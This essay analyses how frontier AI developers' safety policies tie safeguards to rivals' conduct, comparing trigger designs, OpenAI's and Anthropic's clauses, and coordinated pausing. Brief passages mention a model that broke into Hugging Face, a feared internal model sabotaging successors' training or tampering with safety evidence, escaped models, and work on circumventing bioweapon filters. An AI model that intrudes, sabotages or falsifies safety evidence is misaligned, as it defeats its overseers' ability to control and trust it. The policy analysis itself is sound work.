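# Should an AI developer relax its safeguards when one rival does, or only when several do?

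## What is a safeguard clause that depends on rivals, and how can its trigger be set?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The abilities that make these models useful, in programming or biology for instance, could also help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Developers therefore apply safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk of severe harm from a model. Safeguards include filtering out dangerous requests, delaying training or release, and securing the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and use to run the model.

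Developers mostly set out these measures in policies they write themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, Anthropic published the first such policy and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. The policies are voluntary, though GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them. The policies overlap a good deal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found measures for safe deployment in 12 policies, security for model weights in 11 and capability thresholds in 9.

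The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "if-then commitment" for a developer's commitment to apply stated protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two such thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before deploying one. A model at the Critical level could open new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

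These policies are hardest to follow when safeguards are not ready and the developer would have to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they had committed to pause development in that case. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. A clause that releases a developer from a commitment changes little if the commitment was never firm, so the clauses below matter most for the few companies that have made firm commitments.

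### The cost of keeping safeguards alone

Safeguards take time and money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that a careful company accepts limits on what it can build, and spends resources on testing and on research into a system's effects when it could have used them to build something faster. In August 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early signs that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cyber ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the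 computing bill for the activity it covers, but gives no figure for the total delay. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might therefore end up on different release timelines; both were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

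How much a delay hurts a company depends on how much it would gain by being first. A company that arrives early can lock in customers and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But Askell and colleagues note that latecomers often do better, because they can build on the leader's research and act on more information about the market. They present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first gives at least a moderate advantage.

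In those scenarios, the danger is a race to the bottom. One company cuts its safety work to move faster, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs to avoid falling behind. If they all do it, each ends up in about the same competitive position as before, but with riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem, because every company would have preferred mutual restraint but each had a reason to abandon it. Askell and colleagues suggest that older industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid the worst of this because regulation, liability and market forces penalize companies for safety failures. They judged those pressures to be weaker in AI.

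Anthropic also argues, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. In its view, if one developer stopped while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in not pausing, and it concedes in the same passage that the situation "has not yet arisen".

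### The clause, the lapse and the trigger

A developer can respond to the problem with a competitor-conditional clause, a term in its safety policy that makes its safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI's 2025 framework contains one, and Anthropic's 2026 policy ties several commitments to the conduct or position of its competitors.

Such a clause responds to lapses by rivals. A rival lapses when it trains or releases a dangerous model without safeguards comparable to those the clause protects. A company that releases a weak model with no protections has not lapsed, because the model is not dangerous. Nor has a company that protects a dangerous model by unfamiliar but equally effective means. Comparability can be hard to judge in practice, as the dispute of August 2026 shows. OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic said it had no need to, but whether this left Anthropic's safeguards weaker than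 OpenAI's depends on how good they were, which a rival can judge only from outside.

The trigger is the condition that, once rivals have met it, permits the developer to relax its safeguards. The developer may still choose to keep them. The trigger does not determine how far the developer may relax its safeguards, whether to the rival's level or only part of the way, or whether it must restore them if the rival does. A well-drafted clause would address those points separately. What follows covers only the trigger, where the designs differ most.

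### Five ways to set the trigger

Suppose a hypothetical industry has six frontier developers, A to F, which share all frontier compute (the computing power used to train and run the most capable models). A has 30%, B 25%, C and D 15% each, E 10% and F 5%. D is writing a safeguard clause and has to decide what would allow it to relax its safeguards.

D could choose a single-lapse trigger, which fires as soon as any one of the five rivals lapses. It could instead set a count threshold and keep its safeguards until at least k rivals have lapsed. Setting k = 1 gives the single-lapse trigger, k = 3 keeps the safeguards in place through two lapses, and k = 5 keeps them until every rival has lapsed. A compute-share threshold measures the combined size of the lapsed rivals rather than their number, so D might keep its safeguards until those rivals together hold 40% of frontier compute. D could also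 require both a count and a share, such as three lapsed rivals that together hold 40%. The table shows which lapses would release D under each design.

| D's trigger | A lapses | A and B lapse | C, E and F lapse | A, B and C lapse | All five lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one rival (k = 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three of five (k = 3) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All five (k = 5) | No | No | No | No | Yes |
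| 40% of frontier compute | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Three rivals and 40% | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two middle columns show where counting rivals and weighing them by compute share give different results. When the two largest companies lapse, D faces rivals with more than half of all frontier compute and no comparable safeguards, yet a count of three still requires D to keep its own. When the three smaller rivals lapse, the count releases D, although they hold only 30% of the compute between them. Neither event meets the combined trigger, which makes it the slowest design apart from k = 5. The effect of a share threshold also changes as companies grow. If A came to hold 40% by itself, its lapse alone would release D, even though D had meant the clause to be demanding.

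OpenAI's clause is an actual policy, and a release by one other developer can trigger it. The higher thresholds are mostly proposals. Game theorists have long studied players who cooperate as long as enough others do, but their models are not evidence that any company would adopt such a rule or stick to it.

### "Only if all others do" and "if any one does not"

"I will keep my safeguards only if all others keep theirs" is the same rule as "I will relax if any one rival lapses," though the first can sound like a demanding standard for the industry. If there are five rivals, saying that not all five are keeping their safeguards is equivalent to saying that at least one is not. Both wordings therefore release the developer in the same circumstances, and both describe k = 1.

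The word "all" causes the confusion, because it can refer to rivals keeping their safeguards or to rivals relaxing them. A developer that says "I will keep safeguards only if all others do" will relax as soon as one rival does. If it instead says "I will relax only if all others have" and has five rivals, it will keep its safeguards even after four of them relax. A reader skimming a policy for "all competitors" could easily mistake one rule for the other.

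The same translation works for the thresholds in between. A developer that keeps its safeguards while at least four of five rivals keep theirs will relax at the second lapse (k = 2), and one that requires at least three will relax at the third (k = 3). The academic literature usually counts cooperators instead of lapses. *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game* (2021) models a group whose members decide, round after round, whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone. Each follows a rule of the form "cooperate if k or more of the others cooperated last time". In a group of six, the rule that requires five cooperators, which the paper calls the "least tolerant", is the single-lapse trigger, so a high k there corresponds to a low k here.

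The wordings are equivalent when every developer can see what the others are doing, but when the facts are unclear, it matters which side has to be shown. One of Anthropic's commitments applies where the company has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show that they have contained catastrophic risk. Doubt about a single competitor is therefore enough for the commitment to no longer apply, though Anthropic says it may be cautious anyway. OpenAI promises to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed before it adjusts its requirements, so its safeguards stay in place while there is doubt. Two clauses with the same k can have quite different effects if only one counts a rival's silence as a lapse.

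### What a trigger has to do

A trigger is good to the extent that it resists cascades, deters a lone defector, and limits what a developer loses by waiting.

A cascade is a chain in which each developer's relaxation meets the trigger of the next. Suppose all six developers adopt the same clause and, in the worst case, relax as soon as it allows. With k = 1, a lapse by A leads the other five to relax at once. With k = 2, the other five keep their safeguards unless a second company lapses for its own reasons. With k = 3, two companies can lapse independently without triggering the rest. A higher threshold also protects against mistakes. If B wrongly concludes that A has dropped its safeguards, a single-lapse trigger lets B drop its own, and the others can then respond to B's real lapse. Developers need not all pick the same k, and in a mixed group a cascade can stop before it reaches everyone.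 In the model in *The effect of finite population size on the evolutionary dynamics*, players follow trigger rules of this kind without making errors, and some players in a mixed group can stay satisfied and cooperate while others defect.

Deterrence, however, is a reason to keep k low. A company might lapse alone in the hope of moving faster than its rivals. Under k = 1, it can expect all five rivals to follow, which would shrink its lead and add the risk from their models to the risk from its own. That may be enough to stop it. Under k = 3, the first two companies to lapse know that their lapses won't release any rival from its safeguards. Raising k therefore weakens the threat, but this matters only for companies that the threat would have restrained. It would not have restrained a company that expects its rivals to stay careful whatever their policies permit, or one that would lapse whatever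 its rivals did.

A developer that keeps its safeguards after rivals have lapsed loses ground to them until its own trigger fires. A single-lapse trigger keeps this loss close to zero, since the developer can respond as soon as it has confirmed the first lapse. Under k = 3, D must keep paying for monitoring and testing and accepting delays while A and B do not, and it cannot know when, or whether, a third company will lapse. The loss may be small if latecomers can catch up cheaply, and large if an early lead lets A and B lock in customers or buy up scarce chips. Raising a compute-share threshold has the same effect. If D required 60% instead of 40%, it would have to keep its safeguards even after both A and B had lapsed.

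Askell and colleagues had already listed versions of the last two criteria among the conditions that help companies cooperate. These are that a company gains little by not cooperating when others do, and loses little by cooperating when others don't. A higher k makes a chain of lapses less likely, but it can also make both conditions harder to satisfy.

Falling behind while waiting for the trigger can also reduce the benefit of a high threshold. These policies are voluntary, so a developer that has fallen far enough behind can rewrite its policy before the trigger is met. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence for this worry. In the experiment, people played a stylised race in which choosing Unsafe development offered a way to move faster and catch up. Players responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who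 were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The participants were individuals in a game, not companies with boards, lawyers and regulators, so the result is little guide to how large the effect would be at a frontier developer. It does suggest that a developer with a threshold of k = 5 may relax its safeguards once two or three rivals have pulled ahead.

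## What do developers' current policies say?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a policy in which rivals' conduct affects the company's own requirements. One rival is enough to trigger either policy (k = 1), though neither states the trigger as a number. The policies differ in what happens when nobody can tell how careful that rival has been.

### OpenAI's marginal-risk clause

OpenAI's clause is a short section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) headed "Marginal risk", a term for the risk that one developer's model adds to what already exists because of other models. It covers the possibility that "another frontier AI model developer" will develop or release a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust its own requirements, on four conditions:

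- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause doesn't require a second rival to lapse before OpenAI adjusts its safeguards, but it limits any adjustment to the capability area where the lapse occurred. The framework tracks three such areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. If a rival released, without adequate filters, a model that could help a novice make a known pathogen, OpenAI could reconsider its biological safeguards but would have no grounds to change its cyber safeguards.

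The last condition requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than the rival's. If the rival has none, almost any safeguards would meet this condition, leaving the condition about overall risk as the only real limit. The requirement is also unclear when two rivals have relaxed their safeguards to different degrees, since "the other AI developer" could mean either of them. OpenAI does not say in the clause whether it would restore its safeguards if the rival restored its own.

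In its announcement of the framework, OpenAI described the trigger as a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. This broader wording may make little difference in practice. Outsiders can test a released model's filters, but they can rarely examine a model that a company uses only internally, so OpenAI would struggle to confirm a lapse in that model's safeguards.

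Rivals can also influence OpenAI's safeguards through its internal Safety Advisory Group, which judges before a deployment whether the planned safeguards are sufficient. The group considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. OpenAI does not attach the four conditions to this step, and it does not explain how much a rival's weak safeguards should count or in which direction. A rival's lapse could therefore affect the group's judgment without OpenAI announcing that it had used the clause. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decision with oversight from a board committee.

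*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post on the new text, welcomes the marginal-risk section, especially the promise to stay more protective than the rival and to share evidence of it. Its author does not trust OpenAI to keep that promise, but considers a public promise better than none. The post adds that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, if they ever are. Without such a clause, a company that had fallen short would have more reason to hide it.

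The post's larger complaint is that the framework barely constrains OpenAI even without the marginal-risk clause. Safeguards for a High-capability model must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not specify how sure it has to be that they do. If the complaint is right, OpenAI may never need the clause, because it could accept weaker evidence that its safeguards work instead of claiming that a rival had lapsed.

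Some of OpenAI's obligations lie outside the clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document, explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. If a model's remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further protections, with no exception for a rival's lapse. The document also covers smaller disasters, including the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI still decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the legal framework is firmer than the voluntary one mainly because it has no such exception.

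### Anthropic's commitments related to competitors

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates measures the company expects to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. The first group includes maintaining its current protections against chemical and biological misuse, such as classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. Whether Anthropic goes beyond the first group to follow the industry recommendations depends partly on what its rivals do. For a model that could stand in for the world's few leading specialists in designing a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as its present ones, but its industry recommendation would probably require security that could hold off well-funded and well-staffed attackers.

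Appendix A of the policy, in version 3.4 of July 2026, contains the commitments that depend on competitors. There are three:

- **The lead commitment.** This applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
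- **The matching commitment.** This applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that "all competitors" who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
- **The upgrade commitment.** This applies if a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

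The matching commitment is the one that stops applying when a single rival lapses. Suppose that developer D from the six-company example adopts it, and that A, B and D all have highly capable models. If A and B can both show that they have contained the risk, D must match them. If B cannot, D has no such obligation, however careful A is. C, E and F do not count, because they have no highly capable model and will not have one soon. The word "all" is therefore less demanding than it looks, since only two companies have to show that they have contained the risk, instead of five.

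The lead commitment can end even if no developer relaxes its safeguards, because Anthropic would lose its lead to any rival that caught up, however good that rival's safeguards were. The matching commitment might then apply, but only if Anthropic had strong evidence about the rival's safety work. If A caught up with D and kept its safety work private, neither commitment would require D to delay. Neither would require a delay while D was unsure whether A was about to catch up, because the lead commitment applies only if D has clear evidence that A is not.

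Both commitments are also written for highly capable models, which may not exist yet. Anthropic defines a model as highly capable if it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. That happens if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. The doubling is measured against both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the work.

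In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. METR may have measured something different from what the definition covers, although its figure seems close to the threshold. In the July revision, Anthropic explained that it would not consider the threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. Comparing progress with and without AI therefore cannot by itself show whether the threshold has been crossed.

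Anthropic's policy also has a provision closer to OpenAI's clause. If Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, it may still go ahead, partly on the grounds that its own systems add little to the risk that others already pose. It must then explain in its regular Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must approve the report, and if this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve it too.

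This route doesn't specify how many rivals are needed, so in principle the argument could rest on one rival's dangerous model or on the combined effect of many. Anthropic has tighter rules than OpenAI about who must approve such a decision, but it does not promise to remain more protective than the rival whose conduct it cites.

### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters because companies often do not know what their rivals are doing internally. Anthropic acknowledges that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its judgment.

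Suppose D suspects that B's filters are easy to get around but can't test them properly. Under OpenAI's rule, D keeps its safeguards as they are, because suspicion is not rigorous confirmation. Under Anthropic's matching commitment, with B's conduct and k unchanged, D has no obligation to delay, because it lacks strong evidence that B is safe.

The two rules therefore go wrong in opposite ways. A developer following OpenAI's rule may keep its safeguards after a rival has secretly dropped its own, while one following Anthropic's may press ahead because a single rival has not shown that it is being careful, even if every rival is. Anthropic's rule gives careful companies a reason to publish evidence of their safety work, since that is how they can hold Anthropic to the same standard. Anthropic presents this as a way to avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom. But a rival that publishes no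 such evidence loses only Anthropic's promise to match it, which may not be much of a penalty.

This alone doesn't show that Anthropic has the weaker policy. OpenAI's clause lets it reduce safeguards it already requires of itself, while Anthropic's matching commitment adds to what it plans to do anyway. When the facts are unclear, OpenAI falls back on its full requirements and Anthropic on its own plans, so which policy is stronger depends on how demanding those requirements and plans are.

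Anthropic can also choose to be more cautious than its commitments require. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate. Anthropic goes a little further in the current version, saying it would "strongly consider" pausing to improve safety even in cases that Appendix A does not cover. Rivals cannot base their plans on this as they could on a firm commitment, because Anthropic has not said when it would pause.

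### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's policies have taken the conduct of a single rival into account since the first version, in September 2023. That version described an extreme emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In that case, Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments.

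Version 2, of October 2024, set a much lower bar for relaxing safeguards. In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that its own model would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own systems, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause, published six months later, follows much the same reasoning and likewise allows weaker safeguards only if a rival has lapsed.

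Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, changed that default. Anthropic now describes its previous policy as a commitment to bring its models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. That fairly describes the main text of version 2, though the footnote already allowed an exception if rivals were careless. Anthropic argued that pausing alone could leave the world less safe, so it turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the industry and promised to follow them itself only in the situations described in Appendix A. Unless Anthropic is clearly in the lead, its commitment now applies only if rivals have demonstrated that they are taking care too.

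Anthropic replaced its old commitments when they were close to having practical consequences. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of the policy's two thresholds for AI research, but that ruling out a crossing with confidence was becoming hard and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to identify the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had mitigated them. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the policy to avoid this obligation, and the company published a report on those risks for Opus 4.6 anyway.

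Critics saw the change as a retreat. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin listed it among his reasons for doubting Anthropic's commitment to safety, saying that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list, which included delaying the release of a model called Mythos, filtering biological requests very aggressively and supporting a California safety law. The blogger thezvi reproduced both lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepted that the actions Amodei listed had required considerable sacrifice from Anthropic.

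Calvin's description is mostly right but slightly too broad, because Anthropic still promises to delay alone when it has a lead, which is when delaying alone would hurt it least. It did give up its promise to stop when it has close rivals and cannot show that they are careful. Amodei's examples don't really answer Calvin's complaint about what Anthropic has bound itself to do, because they show only what it has chosen to do.

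### Other developers' wording

Google DeepMind has a looser version of the same idea. The February 2025 edition of its *Frontier Safety Framework* states that some safeguards do much less good unless developers adopt them widely, and that DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether relevant organizations across the field adopt similar ones. The framework does not specify how many organizations, or who would have to provide what evidence. The reference to all relevant organizations suggests that one holdout could matter, but the wording would also allow DeepMind to wait until several had refused.

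Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of a list of catastrophic scenarios. On a plain reading, Meta's model would not meet that threshold if another available model already made the same attack possible. One rival's unprotected release could therefore lower what Meta required of itself, without a clause about competitors or any need for Meta to announce a change.

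| Policy | What changes the developer's obligations | Count | If the facts are unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal-risk clause (2025) | Another developer develops or releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | k = 1 | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, matching commitment (2026) | A relevant competitor cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | k = 1 | No commitment to delay |
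| Anthropic, lead commitment (2026) | A competitor catches up, or soon will | One rival, which need not have lapsed | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic, marginal-risk argument (2026) | Other AI systems already pose a high risk | Not stated | Anthropic must make the case in a Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Relevant organizations do not adopt similar protocols | Not stated | Not stated |
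| Meta (2025) | An existing tool already makes the same attack possible | One may be enough | Not stated |

None of these policies requires a second or third lapse before the developer can relax, and none refers to a share of frontier compute.

### What the companies have done so far

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have relaxed a safeguard by citing a rival's lapse. OpenAI's policy requires it to acknowledge such a change publicly, so it could not make one in secret without breaking that policy. However, its Safety Advisory Group's review of baseline risk leaves no comparable public record.

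OpenAI's best-documented changes in 2026 tightened its safeguards. In August it made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its most capable models. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It said it chose to do this despite the competitive disadvantage and without knowing whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

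A developer following OpenAI's clause should behave this way when it is unsure about its rivals. But this is weak evidence that the clause made a difference, because OpenAI was dealing with its own security incidents and had strong reasons to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing.

Anthropic has also held back without citing its competitor commitments. In November 2026 it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times quoted Amodei as saying that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to hold itself to "a higher standard of safety". The April clarification had allowed voluntary pauses of this kind.

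Both companies' rules may soon change. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's cyber ability prompted the rewrite, not a rival's conduct. When OpenAI confirmed two weeks later that Astra was at the Critical level, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still relied on the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. The new version could keep, tighten or drop the marginal-risk clause.

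Anthropic revised its Frontier Safety Roadmap on October 19. The Roadmap lists public goals that accompany the Responsible Scaling Policy but that Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. Among other changes, Anthropic removed a goal it had completed early, which was to develop an automated method for finding ways around its own biological-weapons filters, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Anthropic also plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, because it thinks rules against deploying dangerous models may need to be paired with rules about how fast research proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would be a natural place to specify how many rivals have to slow down, or speed up, before Anthropic changes its own pace.

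### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and development and notify the other participants, who would pause related work. The participants would then study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

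Under coordinated pausing, one company is again enough to trigger a response from the others, but the response is more caution. If A discovers that its new model can design a dangerous pathogen, A stops, and B to F stop similar work until they know how to handle the danger. Under OpenAI's clause, if A went on to release the model without proper safeguards, D could consider relaxing its own. A company could adopt both arrangements because they respond to different events. It would stop when a participant found a danger, and consider relaxing its safeguards only if another developer ignored such a danger.

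The scheme would be very demanding for companies. When OpenAI paused in August 2026, Anthropic carried on. If both had belonged to the scheme and OpenAI's finding about Astra had counted as a failed test, Anthropic would have had to stop related work because of a model it did not own and could not inspect. A developer that expected its test results to halt the industry might also be tempted to test less thoroughly or interpret the results generously.

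Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to organize the scheme: voluntary pauses backed by public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor that runs the tests, and a legal requirement. They thought the idea promising but saw practical and legal obstacles, above all antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. The scheme remains a proposal. In late 2026, OpenAI's leaders called for shared capability thresholds, with each company proving that its safeguards are adequate before it crosses one. InfoCom noted that they did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

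## Is one rival's lapse ever reason enough to relax?

Developers have two reasons for tying their safeguards to what rivals do. One is marginal risk. If a rival already offers a dangerous capability without safeguards, a developer's own safeguards prevent little harm. The other is competition, because a careful developer that falls behind loses influence over how AI is built. A company that appeals to marginal risk is claiming that relaxing would do little damage, while one that appeals to competition can admit that it would do some, because it believes falling behind would do more.

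OpenAI's clause allows only the marginal-risk reason, since it rules out any adjustment that would meaningfully increase overall risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, an October 2025 GovAI policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, found that no company's safety framework openly mentioned competitive disadvantage. Four months later, Anthropic made the competition argument central to its new policy.

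### Weakest link, sum and best shot

How much one lapse matters depends on how the efforts of separate companies combine. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they contributed, is the sum of individual contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides, just as a sea wall protects an island only up to the height of its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and share what they find, and people use the best one.

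Suppose the six developers from the earlier example each have safeguards worth 8 points. F, the smallest, lets its safeguards fall to 1 point, and then D does the same.

| Rule | All six keep safeguards | F lapses | D follows F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link (minimum) | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 48 | 41 | 34 |
| Best shot (maximum) | 8 | 8 | 8 |

F's lapse makes D's safeguards pointless only under the weakest-link rule, even though F has just 5% of frontier compute. Under the sum rule, D's safeguards help as much after the lapse as before. Under the best-shot rule, F's lapse changes nothing, and D's safeguards matter only if D is the last company to have them.

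Real cases rarely fit Hirshleifer's rules exactly. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, studied "weaker-link" goods, for which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still help. The rules also affect how people behave. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people contribute in sequence and found, as theory predicts, the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under best shot. So when a risk follows the weakest-link rule, developers have a strong reason to keep their safeguards until one of them lapses, and much less reason afterwards.

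### Four cases

The table sorts four AI risks by the rule they most resemble. The sorting is based on reasoning about how each harm would occur, because no one can measure these risks well.

| Risk | Closest rule | Does one lapse make D's safeguards pointless? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons from an openly released model | Weakest link | Mostly, if D's model is no more capable |
| Cyberattacks | Between weakest link and sum | No, but they prevent less |
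| Theft of model weights | Weakest link | Only if an equally capable model is freely available |
| Loss of control inside a company | Sum | No |

The case for relaxing after a single lapse is strongest when a rival publishes the weights of a model that can help a novice make a known pathogen. Anyone can then download the model and run it privately. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it hosts itself, but cannot make published weights unavailable. A would-be attacker turned away by the developer's filters can use the rival's model instead, however small the rival is.

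D's filters may still prevent some attacks. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must hold for misuse risk to stay the same: attackers know about the unguarded model, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely. Running an open model takes hardware and some skill, so an attacker might never get F's model working but could easily type questions into D's.

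In May 2025, Anthropic said that its biological threat models involved large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, which is another reason for caution. If the danger grows with the number of users, a popular service that drops its filters adds to the danger even after F's release. F's release also doesn't justify D dropping the filters that block help with designing new pathogens, unless F's model can help with that too.

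**Cyberattacks.** A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyber ability if it removes bottlenecks that currently limit attacks, which could greatly increase their volume. If D's model becomes unguarded as well as A's, attackers can hit more targets, and each model may find flaws that the other misses. Once defenders fix the flaws that A's model found, attackers need new ones, and D's safeguards make those harder to find.

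At OpenAI's Critical threshold, a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI warns that a single actor could then cause a catastrophe, so A's lapse alone might cause most of the harm. This case is closer to the weakest-link rule, but D's safeguards would still be worth keeping if defenders could recover between attacks.

**Theft of weights.** A thief who wants a model with a certain ability will look for the least protected copy. Google DeepMind reasons this way in the September 2025 edition of its framework, which says it may adjust its security if a model is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. If F has published an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing D's, though D would still want to protect its weights for commercial reasons. Williams and colleagues think the EU's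 code of practice lets companies make this comparison with open models when deciding on security, but they find it less clear whether the code permits it for other safeguards.

The situation is different if B keeps its weights private but guards them badly. Perhaps nobody steals them, or one government does and keeps them to itself. Either way, D's security still keeps the capability from everyone else. B's carelessness is a reason to worry about B, but unlike F's release, it doesn't make a dangerous model available to every criminal.

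**Loss of control.** Suppose D uses a powerful model internally to write code and run experiments. Anthropic worries that such a model could sabotage the training of its successors or tamper with the evidence about their safety. D would guard against this by reviewing the code the model writes, monitoring its actions and limiting its access. If A stops monitoring its own model, D's model is no safer, so D's monitoring still prevents as much harm as before.

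Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. Two such models would roughly double the risk, to 1.99% if the chances are independent. The risk could be higher if escaped models shared code or reinforced each other's harmful behaviour. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that researchers can estimate what the risk of a cyberattack would be without AI, but have no such baseline for loss of control.

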